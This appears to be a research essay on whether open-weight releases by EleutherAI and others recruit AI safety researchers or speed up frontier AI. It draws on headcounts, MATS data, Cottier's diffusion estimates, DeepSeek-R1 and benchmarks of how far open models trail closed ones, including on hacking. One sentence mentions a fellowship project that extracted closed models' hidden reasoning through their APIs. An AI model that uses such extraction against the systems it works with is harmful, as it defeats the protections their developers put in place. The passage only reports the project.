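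A group that publishes less also gets less feedback from outsiders and has fewer results to attract newcomers, which may partly explain the Prague alignment group's difficulties. Conjecture still found good applicants, but its founders were already known for their work at EleutherAI. Secrecy probably hurts junior researchers the most, because they may have no public work to show their next employer.

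In 2023 alignment researchers argued about whether even interpretability research was worth publishing if it sped up AI progress. Many of them had considered it fairly safe to publish, but a better understanding of how models work could help developers improve them. Some people wanted to share almost every new insight about AI only in private, among trusted alignment researchers.

Work on sparse autoencoders has helped researchers choose better training data, which can improve capabilities, but secrecy would have prevented much of the follow-up work on EleutherAI's server. Anthropic's rule of weighing each result seems better suited to such cases than a single rule for all interpretability research. A tool for inspecting small models that are already public is much safer to share than a discovery that makes training a frontier model far cheaper.

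### Since 2025

In 2019, OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 and watched what people did with it before releasing a larger one. It didn't release another open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. It tested the gpt-oss models for harmful fine-tuning before anyone outside the company had them.

This is a better way to prepare for an irreversible decision. But it leaves out the question that divided EleutherAI from its critics, which was whether releasing a model helps other developers make faster progress. Even a model that is hard to misuse can speed them up.

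EleutherAI's work on removing dangerous subjects from training data suggests that a developer might also be able to change a risky model enough to make publishing it reasonable.

Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that aims to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction. He had already warned politicians about AI risk, including at the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023 and before Canada's House of Commons. His work now depends much more on talking publicly about that risk than on giving people models to study.

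## Who enters safety research, and what part open models play

Leahy's figure for how many people EleutherAI brought into alignment covered five members of one group. By 2025 more than a thousand people worked on AI safety, and researchers had surveyed some of them and their colleagues about how they got there. If open models had produced many counterfactual recruits, people who would not work on safety without a model's release, respondents should have mentioned the models. In the published results, they named friends, organisations, books and forums instead. But the most detailed survey dates from 2020, when EleutherAI was a few months old and hadn't released a model.

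### The size of the field

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* put the field at about 400 people in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. It also cites a paper that found new alignment preprints and forum posts rising from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. An update in September 2025 raised the headcount estimate to about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. Both estimates are in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

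The update works from lists of organisations. Its author searched for safety groups with an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The technical list has 70 entries, from Anthropic to individual professors' research groups. The number of technical staff fits a curve that rises 21% a year, with slow growth in the 2010s and much faster growth from about 2020.

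This method misses people who work on safety outside self-described safety organisations. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI also objected that his centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. The list also overcounts at least once, because Apart Research appears twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another. The omissions are probably larger. Most of the safety papers in the 2026 conference count, for instance, had no known link to a safety organisation or funder.

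The list includes five technical safety staff at EleutherAI and ten at Conjecture, together about 2% of the total. EleutherAI's count understates its influence because it leaves out people who moved to other employers, such as Leo Gao. Still, most of the field's growth happened elsewhere.

### Why growth after a release proves little

Technical safety research began to grow quickly in about 2020, the year EleutherAI started. OpenAI released GPT-3 the same year but kept its weights private. Anthropic, MATS and Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, all began in 2021. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Meta's first Llama model followed less than three months later. In 2023 the British government set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which has an estimated 50 technical staff and is the largest entry on the 2025 list. Organisations founded in 2023 or later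 account for nearly 40% of the technical staff. Open models may have interested some of these people in safety, but ChatGPT may have too, and the growth also required funding for the jobs.

Delays make the timing harder to interpret. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, and many of them work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy estimated from its 2020 survey that people came to its advisers' attention an average of two to four years after first hearing about EA or related ideas. If open models recruit people with a similar delay, a student who first ran GPT-J in June 2021 might not be counted as a researcher until some time between 2023 and 2025. By then ChatGPT had also brought people in, and someone would have to ask her to find out which group she belonged to.

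Training programmes grew over the same period. MATS now gives each fellow $1,250 a week, housing, and $2,000 worth of computing power a week. Before its summer 2026 programme, MATS reported that it had trained 446 fellows and that about 80% of its alumni worked directly on AI safety or security. That would be roughly 360 people, equal to a third of the 2025 count, although the two figures are based on different definitions of safety work.

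Open models may also explain part of MATS's effect, because its fellows need models to study and many use open ones. Open weights could help a programme like this turn more interested people into researchers, even if the weights rarely cause the interest.

### How people say they got involved

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. The foundation invited people it or its advisers thought likely to have especially valuable careers in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-term future and includes reducing risks from AI, and received 217 responses. The sample is therefore selective and extends beyond AI safety.

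The survey asked people what had made them likely to do more good than peers with similar abilities and backgrounds. They first wrote down everything that seemed important since they were teenagers, then chose up to four factors. Open Philanthropy received 867 of these choices. About 62% of them did not match any particular person, organisation, piece of writing or discussion group, and ranged from a supportive family to "EA community". Rose gives this approximate breakdown for the rest:

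| Influence | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| Organisations | 40% |
| Particular people, through direct contact | 30% |
| Books, articles, blogs and other content | 15% |
| Local groups and online forums | 10% |

No open model or software project appears in the published results, though Open Philanthropy listed only the ten highest scorers on each measure. OpenAI did well on some measures, mainly when the foundation gave some respondents more weight than others, because OpenAI's employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

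Open Philanthropy also asked how people first came across effective altruism or related ideas. In 79 of the 217 cases (36%), somebody they knew played a part. No individual introduced more than two of the respondents. Others found the ideas through a university class, the careers website 80,000 Hours or a blog post about superintelligence.

The answers give more support to public discussion than to open models. LessWrong and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* introduced a larger share of these respondents than of those in a broader survey of effective altruists. But Rose found that organisations and writing associated with the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, got negative responses more often than others did. The survey went to people who had stayed, so it would have missed most of those whom these discussions put off entirely.

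The broader survey, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, had about ten times as many respondents. When asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, respondents most often selected personal contact with other effective altruists, the 80,000 Hours website, the charity evaluator GiveWell and local groups. These were also the four most common answers to the question of what had been important for getting involved.

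These surveys are a poor test of EleutherAI's influence. Rose thinks most of the influences Open Philanthropy recorded took effect between 2015 and 2018, but EleutherAI didn't release a model until March 2021. The ways people discover a subject can also change quickly. Only 3% of EA Survey respondents who got involved before 2017 had first heard about effective altruism on a podcast, compared with about 7% of all respondents, mostly because of one popular show.

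The survey could also record an open project's influence under another heading. If asked which four things mattered most, Shivanshu Purohit might have named a friend from EleutherAI's server. The survey would have put that answer in its category for particular people, even though he would not have met the friend without the model. A better survey would ask people how they met whoever persuaded them.

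Courses have since collected some information about newcomers. The organisers of one alignment course offered places to 342 people and estimated from their application forms that only 18 (5%) already worked on AI safety. Such a course can reach people before they have chosen a career. But everyone who applied was already interested enough in alignment to study it, and the organisers asked about applicants' experience and plans, not where their interest came from. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* describes another course survey, in which the vast majority of 61 respondents planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next. Such plans are weak evidence of whether people found safety work or stayed in it.

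### Bengio, Hinton and closed models

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing the neural networks behind modern AI, and in 2023 both publicly changed their minds about its dangers. Their shift is clearer than that of most alignment researchers, because there is no record of what most of those researchers had planned to do before.

Bengio has said that ChatGPT made him think human-level AI could arrive much sooner than he had expected. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He turned his research towards safety, and in 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer designs for AI. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Chatbots had impressed him, including Google's PaLM, which could explain why a joke was funny. He had previously thought that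 AI more intelligent than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer believed that.

Neither company had published the weights of these models. An impressive model was enough, as GPT-3 had been for Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture. But anyone could try ChatGPT for free, so public access may have mattered even though access to the weights didn't. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, saw the same progress and kept arguing that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence.

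We can't learn much about the average recruit from two famous scientists, who could get funding, colleagues and computing power as soon as they decided to work on safety. A student just as worried by ChatGPT would have had none of these, and would have found it much harder to get started without a model to download.

### From an open model to a job

A newcomer can start a project on an open model without anyone's permission. They can download a small model, try to reproduce a published interpretability result, then change part of the experiment and see whether the result still holds. Free software makes this easier. For example, Joseph Bloom, who has a degree in computational biology and statistics, maintained one widely used package for examining language models and wrote another for working with sparse autoencoders.

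EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* describes a five-week online programme for people with no research experience. Experienced researchers mentor the participants, who get credit for work that may lead to a publication. EleutherAI got the idea from a conversation on its server about how many such people were arriving and offering to help, when nobody had a good way to get them started. The organisers had no budget, but they found 12 projects, of which 10 continued past the first week.

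Next, the newcomer publishes something that employers can judge. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organisations concerned with AGI described what they look for in applicants and strongly recommended working in public by writing blog posts, making videos or building useful tools. An open model helps because readers can rerun the experiment and check the result. The leaders' advice is not specific to open models, though, and the training programmes they recommended most often were courses and fellowships, with BlueDot's introductory courses first.

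Published work also helps people get into a fellowship. In practice, applicants to MATS need some tangible research output, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, according to MATS. Staff used a language model to remove applicants who clearly fell short and to score the others. On the experimental research track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, and about 120 received offers.

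Fellows then spend 12 weeks on research with a mentor, who can later recommend them to employers. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, and concluded that a trusted colleague's experience of working with a candidate mattered more than interviews, credentials or even publications. Organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they had to avoid hiring the wrong person. A project on an open model can help someone get a mentor's attention, but it doesn't replace the mentor's recommendation.

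Bloom followed this route almost exactly. He wrote software for studying models, joined MATS under the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, and now leads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute. Nina Panickssery did her best-known work during the MATS fellowship, steering the open model Llama 2 by changing its activations, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, she published a paper on this work, then joined Anthropic as a research scientist.

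Other fellows study closed models. One recent MATS project showed how to extract the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through their APIs. Another former fellow, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, had no academic background and later helped evaluate GPT-4 before its release. Someone good at finding flaws in chatbots can therefore start without access to a model's weights, though this approach wouldn't help much with interpretability.

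It's less clear that MATS changes what people want to do. Robert Krzyzanowski wrote that before MATS he was strongly interested in alignment but had few relevant skills and little idea how to begin. Thomas Larsen said that without the programme he would have been studying a mathematical theory of alignment on his own. Both were already heading towards the field, so MATS made them better researchers sooner but didn't recruit them to it.

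The field can also employ only a limited number of newcomers. The people MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience described moving into AI safety as their most complicated career change. If experienced people struggle this much, many people who first become interested in safety through an open model may never get a job in it.

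### Who stays, and who joins the frontier companies

MATS says 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021 and 75% of its alumni now work on AI alignment, transparency or security. An earlier figure of 80% covered a smaller group, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean people have been leaving. Neither figure shows how long alumni stay in the field or whether they would have chosen it without MATS.

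A separate review of 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, found a similar share in safety work. Only 12.4% of the alumni had done another safety fellowship first, which suggests that most fellowships recruit people who have not followed the usual sequence of programmes. The reviewer produced the career figures quickly, with help from AI tools and without a formal definition of safety work.

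The same review gives the best available estimate of how many fellows move into the companies' other work. About 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier companies outside a team explicitly devoted to safety. The estimate isn't broken down by company, and it doesn't show how many of the 30 did capabilities research. It also excludes everyone on the safety teams, so 4.5% is much too low for anyone who accepts Ngo's argument that alignment researchers at these companies helped to speed up AI.

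MATS's own alumni survey should provide a better number, but its table is hard to believe. The survey had 123 respondents in the third quarter of 2025. For one group of 18, the table puts 94% at safety organisations and 100% at frontier companies. Across the groups, the share at frontier companies ranges from 50% to 100%, while MATS's summary says that 50% to over 80% work at safety non-profits or safety businesses. The categories may overlap, or a column may be mislabelled. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

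An earlier review gives a very different impression. In spring 2024, some fellows stayed on for extra months of funded research after the main programme. MATS reported that most of them had hoped to join a frontier company, but it found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. Some may have joined one later, and former fellows do work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but these sources don't show what proportion of all MATS alumni they make up.

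According to the interviews from late 2025, safety researchers at frontier companies test new ideas, while separate engineers build those ideas into products without making the models worse at other tasks. The companies mostly fill these engineering jobs from their existing staff. Former fellows have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they have a specialism such as evaluating language models. This makes it less likely that fellowships mainly supply product engineers, though researchers can still move into that work after being hired.

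EleutherAI's May 2026 retrospective doesn't give the number of participants in its summer programme who found jobs, entered other fellowships or joined frontier companies. The programme had ended only about nine months earlier, so it was too soon to measure retention. A short follow-up survey of the 99 people who finished would still be worth doing, particularly since EleutherAI accepts anyone interested in AI research, whether or not they care about safety.

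### Openness also recruits builders

AI companies have long used openness to recruit. In a January 2016 email to Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever called sharing everything the right short-term strategy for OpenAI "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." Sutskever was trying to attract the best AI researchers, most of whom did not work on safety.

The economist Scott Stern found evidence that biologists value the freedom to publish. In a 2004 paper, he compared the job offers each scientist received, because the best scientists often get both more money and more freedom, which would distort a comparison between people. Most were postdoctoral researchers looking for their next position. Among offers to the same scientist, employers that allowed publication paid roughly 25% less. His sample was small, and those employers may also have been more pleasant in other ways. Publishing a paper is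 also different from releasing a model's weights. Even so, an AI company that publishes its work could plausibly attract better people for the same pay.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, made a similar argument in a 2024 interview. He said that DeepSeek lost little by publishing papers and open-sourcing models, and that engineers find it rewarding when other people build on their work. He thought this gave the company a cultural appeal. DeepSeek was trying to build AGI and already had some of the strongest open models, so the people it attracted were likely to speed up AI.

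Open projects appeal to people who want to learn, get credit for their work and spend time with good engineers. These motives have little to do with safety, so the projects also attract people who want to build AI systems, and they far outnumber those who want to work on safety. If a release drew newcomers into AI research in the same proportions as the 2026 conference papers, only about one in twelve would work on safety. EleutherAI's server may have drawn a much higher share because its members talked about alignment so often, but there is no obvious reason to expect the same from a company that publishes models without such discussion.

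### A study that could isolate the effect

A programme with more good applicants than places could test this with a lottery. EleutherAI's summer programme, for example, turned away most of its applicants in 2025. The organisers would reject anyone who couldn't do the work, assign places at random among the rest, and then follow both those who got a place and those who didn't for about five years. They would need to advertise the programme as a chance to work on AI models, without mentioning safety, because otherwise most applicants would be people who had already decided to work on safety.

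The organisers could also separate the effect of open weights from the effect of discussion. Half the participants would work on a model they could download, and the others would use an equally capable one through an API. Half of each group would join a server where people regularly discussed alignment, and the rest would join one that covered only their projects. Before learning their assignments, applicants would write down what they expected to be doing in five years. Reviewers who didn't know the assignments would later classify everyone's job as safety, capabilities or something else, with a separate category for disputed work such as RLHF.

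The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 20% of people who used the API eventually worked on safety, and the organisers wanted to detect an increase to 30% among those who had the weights. The number needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.3. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't real and an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The study would need about 290 people in each group, or 580 in total. It could also test the influence of discussion with the same 580 people, because each would be in one group for access and one for discussion. With only the 142 people whom EleutherAI accepted in 2025, the smallest increase the study could reliably detect would be from 20% to about 41%. EleutherAI would probably have to combine participants from several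 summers, or run the study with other programmes.

A lottery like this would measure what happens to people who apply to a research programme, but it would miss someone who downloads a model at home and changes career without applying to one. A developer that already releases its models in stages could study such cases by giving a random half of interested universities the weights six months before everyone else. Researchers could then compare how many students at each university began safety projects and how many went to work on making AI more capable.

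## How much an open release speeds up AI development

An open release can help the leading companies reach new capabilities sooner, which moves the frontier. It can also help everyone else reach capabilities the leaders already have. People who fear that AGI will arrive before alignment research is ready worry most about the frontier. Helping others catch up affects the frontier only indirectly, for instance if the leaders feel they have to hurry.

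Rethink Priorities' 2022 study *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* gives the most detailed estimates. In it, Ben Cottier traced how models like GPT-3 spread from one developer to others. He examined nine models in detail and questioned some of the people who built them. Most of his figures are best guesses with a 90% interval, a range he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

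### Did the GPT-3 paper do 99% of the damage?

EleutherAI claimed that the GPT-3 paper did more than 99% of GPT-3's damage because "the only secret was that it was possible". OpenAI had shown that a fairly simple model improves greatly as it gets bigger, so anyone with enough money could now build one like it.

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and open-source tools. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google had lacked the insight that such models are very useful and improve predictably with size. Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 brought their work on larger language models forward by six months, with an interval of one to 18 months.

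He also estimated that GPT-3 appeared about 11 months before experts would have expected it. He combined three estimates of how early it was:

- 25 months, from the trend in the computing power used to train notable models;
- 2 months, from a similar trend, allowing for the fact that some models use about ten times more than average;
- 12 months, from a researcher's remark that GPT-3 had pushed other companies in this direction about a year early.

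He gave these estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The answer depends heavily on how much weight each estimate gets, since the estimates range from two months to more than two years. Still, other developers plausibly learned something from GPT-3 sooner than they otherwise would have.

It's less clear that they learned it from the GPT-3 paper. Cottier found that excitement about GPT-3 grew most after people began posting examples from OpenAI's API on Twitter. Geoffrey Irving told him that DeepMind staff had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, months before the paper, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". EleutherAI listed six models to show that others were acquiring the technology. One of them, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, also dates from 2019, so it is evidence that the technology was spreading, but the paper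 can't have caused it.

If the 99% figure is right and the paper sped up the leading companies by six months, the API and all the later copies together added less than two days. Cottier thought the copies' effect was small, but he didn't put it that low. He considered the training code published with GPT-NeoX-20B, Meta's OPT-175B and BigScience's BLOOM, and was 90% confident that it would bring new models from the leading companies forward by no more than a month. His estimates are compatible with the paper having caused most of the speedup, but they don't support the 99% figure.

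They also concern only acceleration, not misuse. A spammer who can't afford to train a model gets nothing from a paper, but can use open weights immediately. If EleutherAI meant to include misuse, its figure is even harder to defend.

If most of the speedup comes from the first demonstration of a new ability, an open project that makes that demonstration could speed up the whole field.

### Code and training data

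Cottier made separate estimates for the things a developer can publish along with a result. Two of the estimates concern hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as how much the model changes at each step. OpenAI had published GPT-3's hyperparameters, and EleutherAI reused them because it could not afford to search for its own.

| What would help | Who would gain | Time saved | 90% interval |
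|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training code | EleutherAI, on GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| GPT-3's training code | Meta, on OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them | EleutherAI, on GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| GPT-3's hyperparameters | EleutherAI, on GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |

To estimate how much time open training code saves, Cottier looked at how long each project took. EleutherAI worked on its code from December 2020 until it released its model in February 2022, mostly with part-time volunteers. Meta's log of the OPT project covers only about 11 weeks, and its engineers had more experience, so he expected open code to save them less time. He also estimated that knowing GPT-3's hyperparameters saved anyone copying the model about 8% of the computing cost, or $440,000, with an interval of 1% to 20%.

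In all these cases, a leader's information helps a follower. EleutherAI was a follower whose published information might help the leaders, but most of its code was much less valuable to them because they already had their own. EleutherAI had built on NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, which were open tools from much larger companies. Sid Black told Cottier that he found these tools frustrating and slow to extend but was glad to have them.

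Much richer developers also trained models on data from the Pile, EleutherAI's dataset. Meta's paper on OPT-175B lists part of the Pile among the model's training data, and Meta drew on the Pile again in 2023, using its Books3 collection to train the first Llama model. Many of the datasets Microsoft and NVIDIA used to train Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model announced in 2021, also came from the Pile. The open models OPT and Llama helped outsiders catch up, but Megatron-Turing NLG was larger than any other published model of its general design when it appeared.

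Those companies may not have needed the Pile. Volunteers had built it without funding, so a large company could have paid for a substitute. Cottier thought the Pile might have saved Meta more than a week on OPT-175B, but he wasn't sure, because adapting someone else's data can cause more trouble than it saves. A saving of days or weeks also seems reasonable for Megatron-Turing NLG.

### GPT-J's design in a Google model

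There is direct evidence that a leading company adopted a method published with GPT-J, an EleutherAI model. Each layer of a language model normally performs two main operations. Attention combines information from different words, and the other operation processes each word's information separately. Most models at the time did these one after the other, but Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki designed GPT-J to do them in parallel.

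Google adopted this arrangement for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that it announced in April 2022, and credited Wang and Komatsuzaki in its paper. Google reported that it made training about 15% faster at large scale. In a run that would otherwise take 60 days, that would save about eight days:

60 − 60 / 1.15 ≈ 8

Google's engineers might have found the method themselves, and they might have used the time saved to train the model for longer instead of finishing sooner. So the method probably speeds up each large model by days, though small gains add up if every later model uses it.

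PaLM is evidence against the claim that EleutherAI's models were too far behind to matter. GPT-J had about 3% as many parameters as GPT-3, but Google still used part of its design, which shows that a group can be far behind in computing power and ahead in one detail. However, Google needed only a description of the design, so EleutherAI could have had the same effect on PaLM while keeping GPT-J's weights private. It could also have released the weights without that effect, if others had already found the method.

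The leading companies now publish much less about how they train their models, so outsiders would probably not learn of a similar case today. The lack of recent examples is therefore only weak evidence that these companies have stopped borrowing from open models.

### Weights that others build on

Once the weights are public, people can improve a model without paying to train it from scratch. Cottier guessed that OPT-175B and BLOOM would bring forward better performance on practical tasks by half a month, with an interval of zero to two months. He expected the two models to at least double the amount of relevant research, mostly on prompting and fine-tuning. He expected little effect on abilities that come from training on more data with more computing power, because studying an existing model doesn't help a company get more chips.

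Open release may have sped up progress in image generation. After Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, outside developers built ControlNet, which lets a user specify the layout or pose in an image, and found better ways to fine-tune and combine models. Stable Diffusion was never the best image generator, but some alignment researchers think this work advanced the state of the art. Others doubt the same has happened with language models. They argue, for example, that even without open models, people would have used APIs to develop the useful methods for building agents.

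That objection is plausible for prompting, but less so for methods that require changing the weights, such as the compression and model-combining techniques that CSET found in papers using open models. These techniques help followers directly, and they would also advance the frontier if a leading company could use them to train or run its own model more cheaply.

### Engineers trained on open projects

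According to Rethink Priorities, a lack of machine-learning and engineering expertise was the second biggest obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, after a lack of computing power. An open project can reduce the shortage of expertise by teaching people on the job.

In 2022, even a few trained engineers could make a difference. The core teams Cottier could count, across several large models, had 73 members in total. Ben Wang's move from EleutherAI to OpenAI may therefore have advanced the frontier more than GPT-J's weights did, since a leading company gained someone who had already built a large model. By contrast, the EleutherAI members who joined Stability AI mainly strengthened a company that released open image generators.

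Not all of their later work counts as acceleration, because a good engineer might have joined an AI company without EleutherAI, or taken a job that somebody equally good would have filled. The gain is the difference in skill, or the training time the employer saved. Nobody has measured this for EleutherAI's former members.

### DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but didn't publish the training method. DeepSeek released R1, an open model of the same kind, on 20 January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that R1 came out 130 days after a closed model first reached its score on an index of general ability.

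DeepSeek also explained how it had trained R1. The model attempted many problems in subjects such as maths and coding, a program checked the answers, and the training rewarded correct ones. DeepSeek then used R1's output to train smaller Qwen and Llama models to reason, and released those as well. About a week later, Hugging Face started an open project to reproduce the training.

OpenAI had already demonstrated that reasoning models work, so DeepSeek's R1 mainly showed other developers how to build them. That helped developers who were behind far more than it helped the leaders. OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, in December, a month before R1 came out. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five weeks after R1, probably too soon for DeepSeek's paper to have influenced it much.

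R1 put commercial pressure on the leading AI companies. Sam Altman praised it publicly and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had said before R1 came out that o3-mini was about two weeks away, so it isn't an example of R1 speeding up a release. Altman also said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source, and the company released its gpt-oss models that August.

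A company can also release a model sooner without building it sooner. If OpenAI had already finished a model, releasing it a month early would give customers earlier access but wouldn't immediately make the company's best internal models more capable. The early release could still affect safety if OpenAI spent less time on testing.

The biggest technology companies kept increasing their spending after R1's release, even though Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day. Nvidia's shares fell partly because investors thought cheaper training would reduce demand for its chips. If they had been right, R1 would have slowed the growth in computing power.

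R1 also took few customers from the leading companies, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But they think two open models from 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth. Open models like these could put much more pressure on the leading companies than R1 did.

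### How far behind open models are

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on which abilities researchers test and which closed models they count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tests hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar result from a separate index of hacking ability.

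| Estimate | Ability | Open models covered | Average or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | about 3 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
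| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

For each day, Epoch takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date, and Epoch averages it over the period. To decide whether a model is clearly better, Epoch resamples the benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. An open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples.

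That rule favors open models. If Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag in 2026 would be six months instead of four. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers focus on the public ones. A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks found a lag of about four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Some companies also hold back their best models, so the frontier is more advanced than published models suggest.

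Raschka's figures show how much an open model's lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December, simply because 29 days had passed. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

AISI's test covered several levels of hacking skill. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a task that required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it ran fewer of these tests. It also didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

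The gap has narrowed, but CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concluded that even GLM-5.2, which it judged to be probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warned that its result doesn't show whether open models will soon repeat the large jump it saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

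In 2022 Cottier thought there was a 70% chance that, for the next five years, at least one developer able to match the best language models within a year would keep deliberately spreading those abilities. His prediction has held so far, although the developers doing this closest to the frontier are now mostly Chinese companies rather than Meta, his main example.

### Why a short lag weakens the defence

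EleutherAI argued to Hobbhahn and Räuker that its models were too far behind the frontier to matter much. When GPT-NeoX-20B came out, DeepMind and Google had already built better models than GPT-3, so this defence was reasonable for that release.

An open model is more likely to speed up AI development if it is only three or four months behind the leading developers' models. Improvements that outsiders find for it are more likely to work on those models too. If its developer publishes the training method, the leaders may still have time to use it in their next model. Customers may also switch to the open model, which gives the leaders a reason to hurry.

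But the lag by itself doesn't measure acceleration. Suppose the leading company reaches some level of ability in June, and an open model reaches it in October. The lag is four months. If nobody had ever released an open model, the leading company might have reached that level in August instead, so open releases brought it forward by two months. Or it might have got there in June anyway, so open releases made no difference. The lag is the same in both cases:

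lag = date the open model gets there − date the closed model gets there

acceleration = date the closed model would have got there without open releases − date it did get there

Researchers can measure the lag between closed and open models from two observed dates, but they can't observe when the closed model would have reached the same capability without open releases. CAISI's comparison of American and Chinese models has the same limitation. The Decoder reports that both groups have become better at hacking since early 2025 and that the Chinese models remain behind, but this doesn't show whether the American models would have improved more slowly without the competition.

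The lag between leaders and followers can shrink even when open models contribute nothing to the frontier. A follower can catch up by training on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation, without discovering anything the leader doesn't know. If open research helped leaders and followers equally, both would reach each level of ability sooner, but the lag wouldn't change.

Asking what the leading developers took from open models would be more useful. PaLM is a good example because Google named the method it adopted and reported how much faster it made training. A company could privately tell a government or an outside auditor which published methods it had adopted and how much computing power each one saved. Researchers could then add up the savings without the company having to publish its designs.

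### Spending by closed companies

Defenders of open models can argue that all these effects are tiny compared with those of the leading developers' own work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. These companies build most of the data centres that the leading developers use.

Cottier's work supports this argument. He found that access to computing power was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, and he expected more computing power and data to drive most future progress. A leading company that can buy several times as many chips doesn't gain much from an old training codebase or an academic's fine-tuned copy of Llama. Together, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B probably sped up the frontier by a few weeks at most, unless the people trained at EleutherAI mattered much more than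 the evidence suggests.

The argument is less convincing for open models released today, because companies decide how much to spend partly by looking at their competitors. If GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 takes customers from a closed company, that company might raise more money to stay ahead. It might also have to cut its prices, leaving it less money for research. Cloutier and colleagues see clear signs of stronger competition, but lower prices for users don't show which of these effects is bigger.

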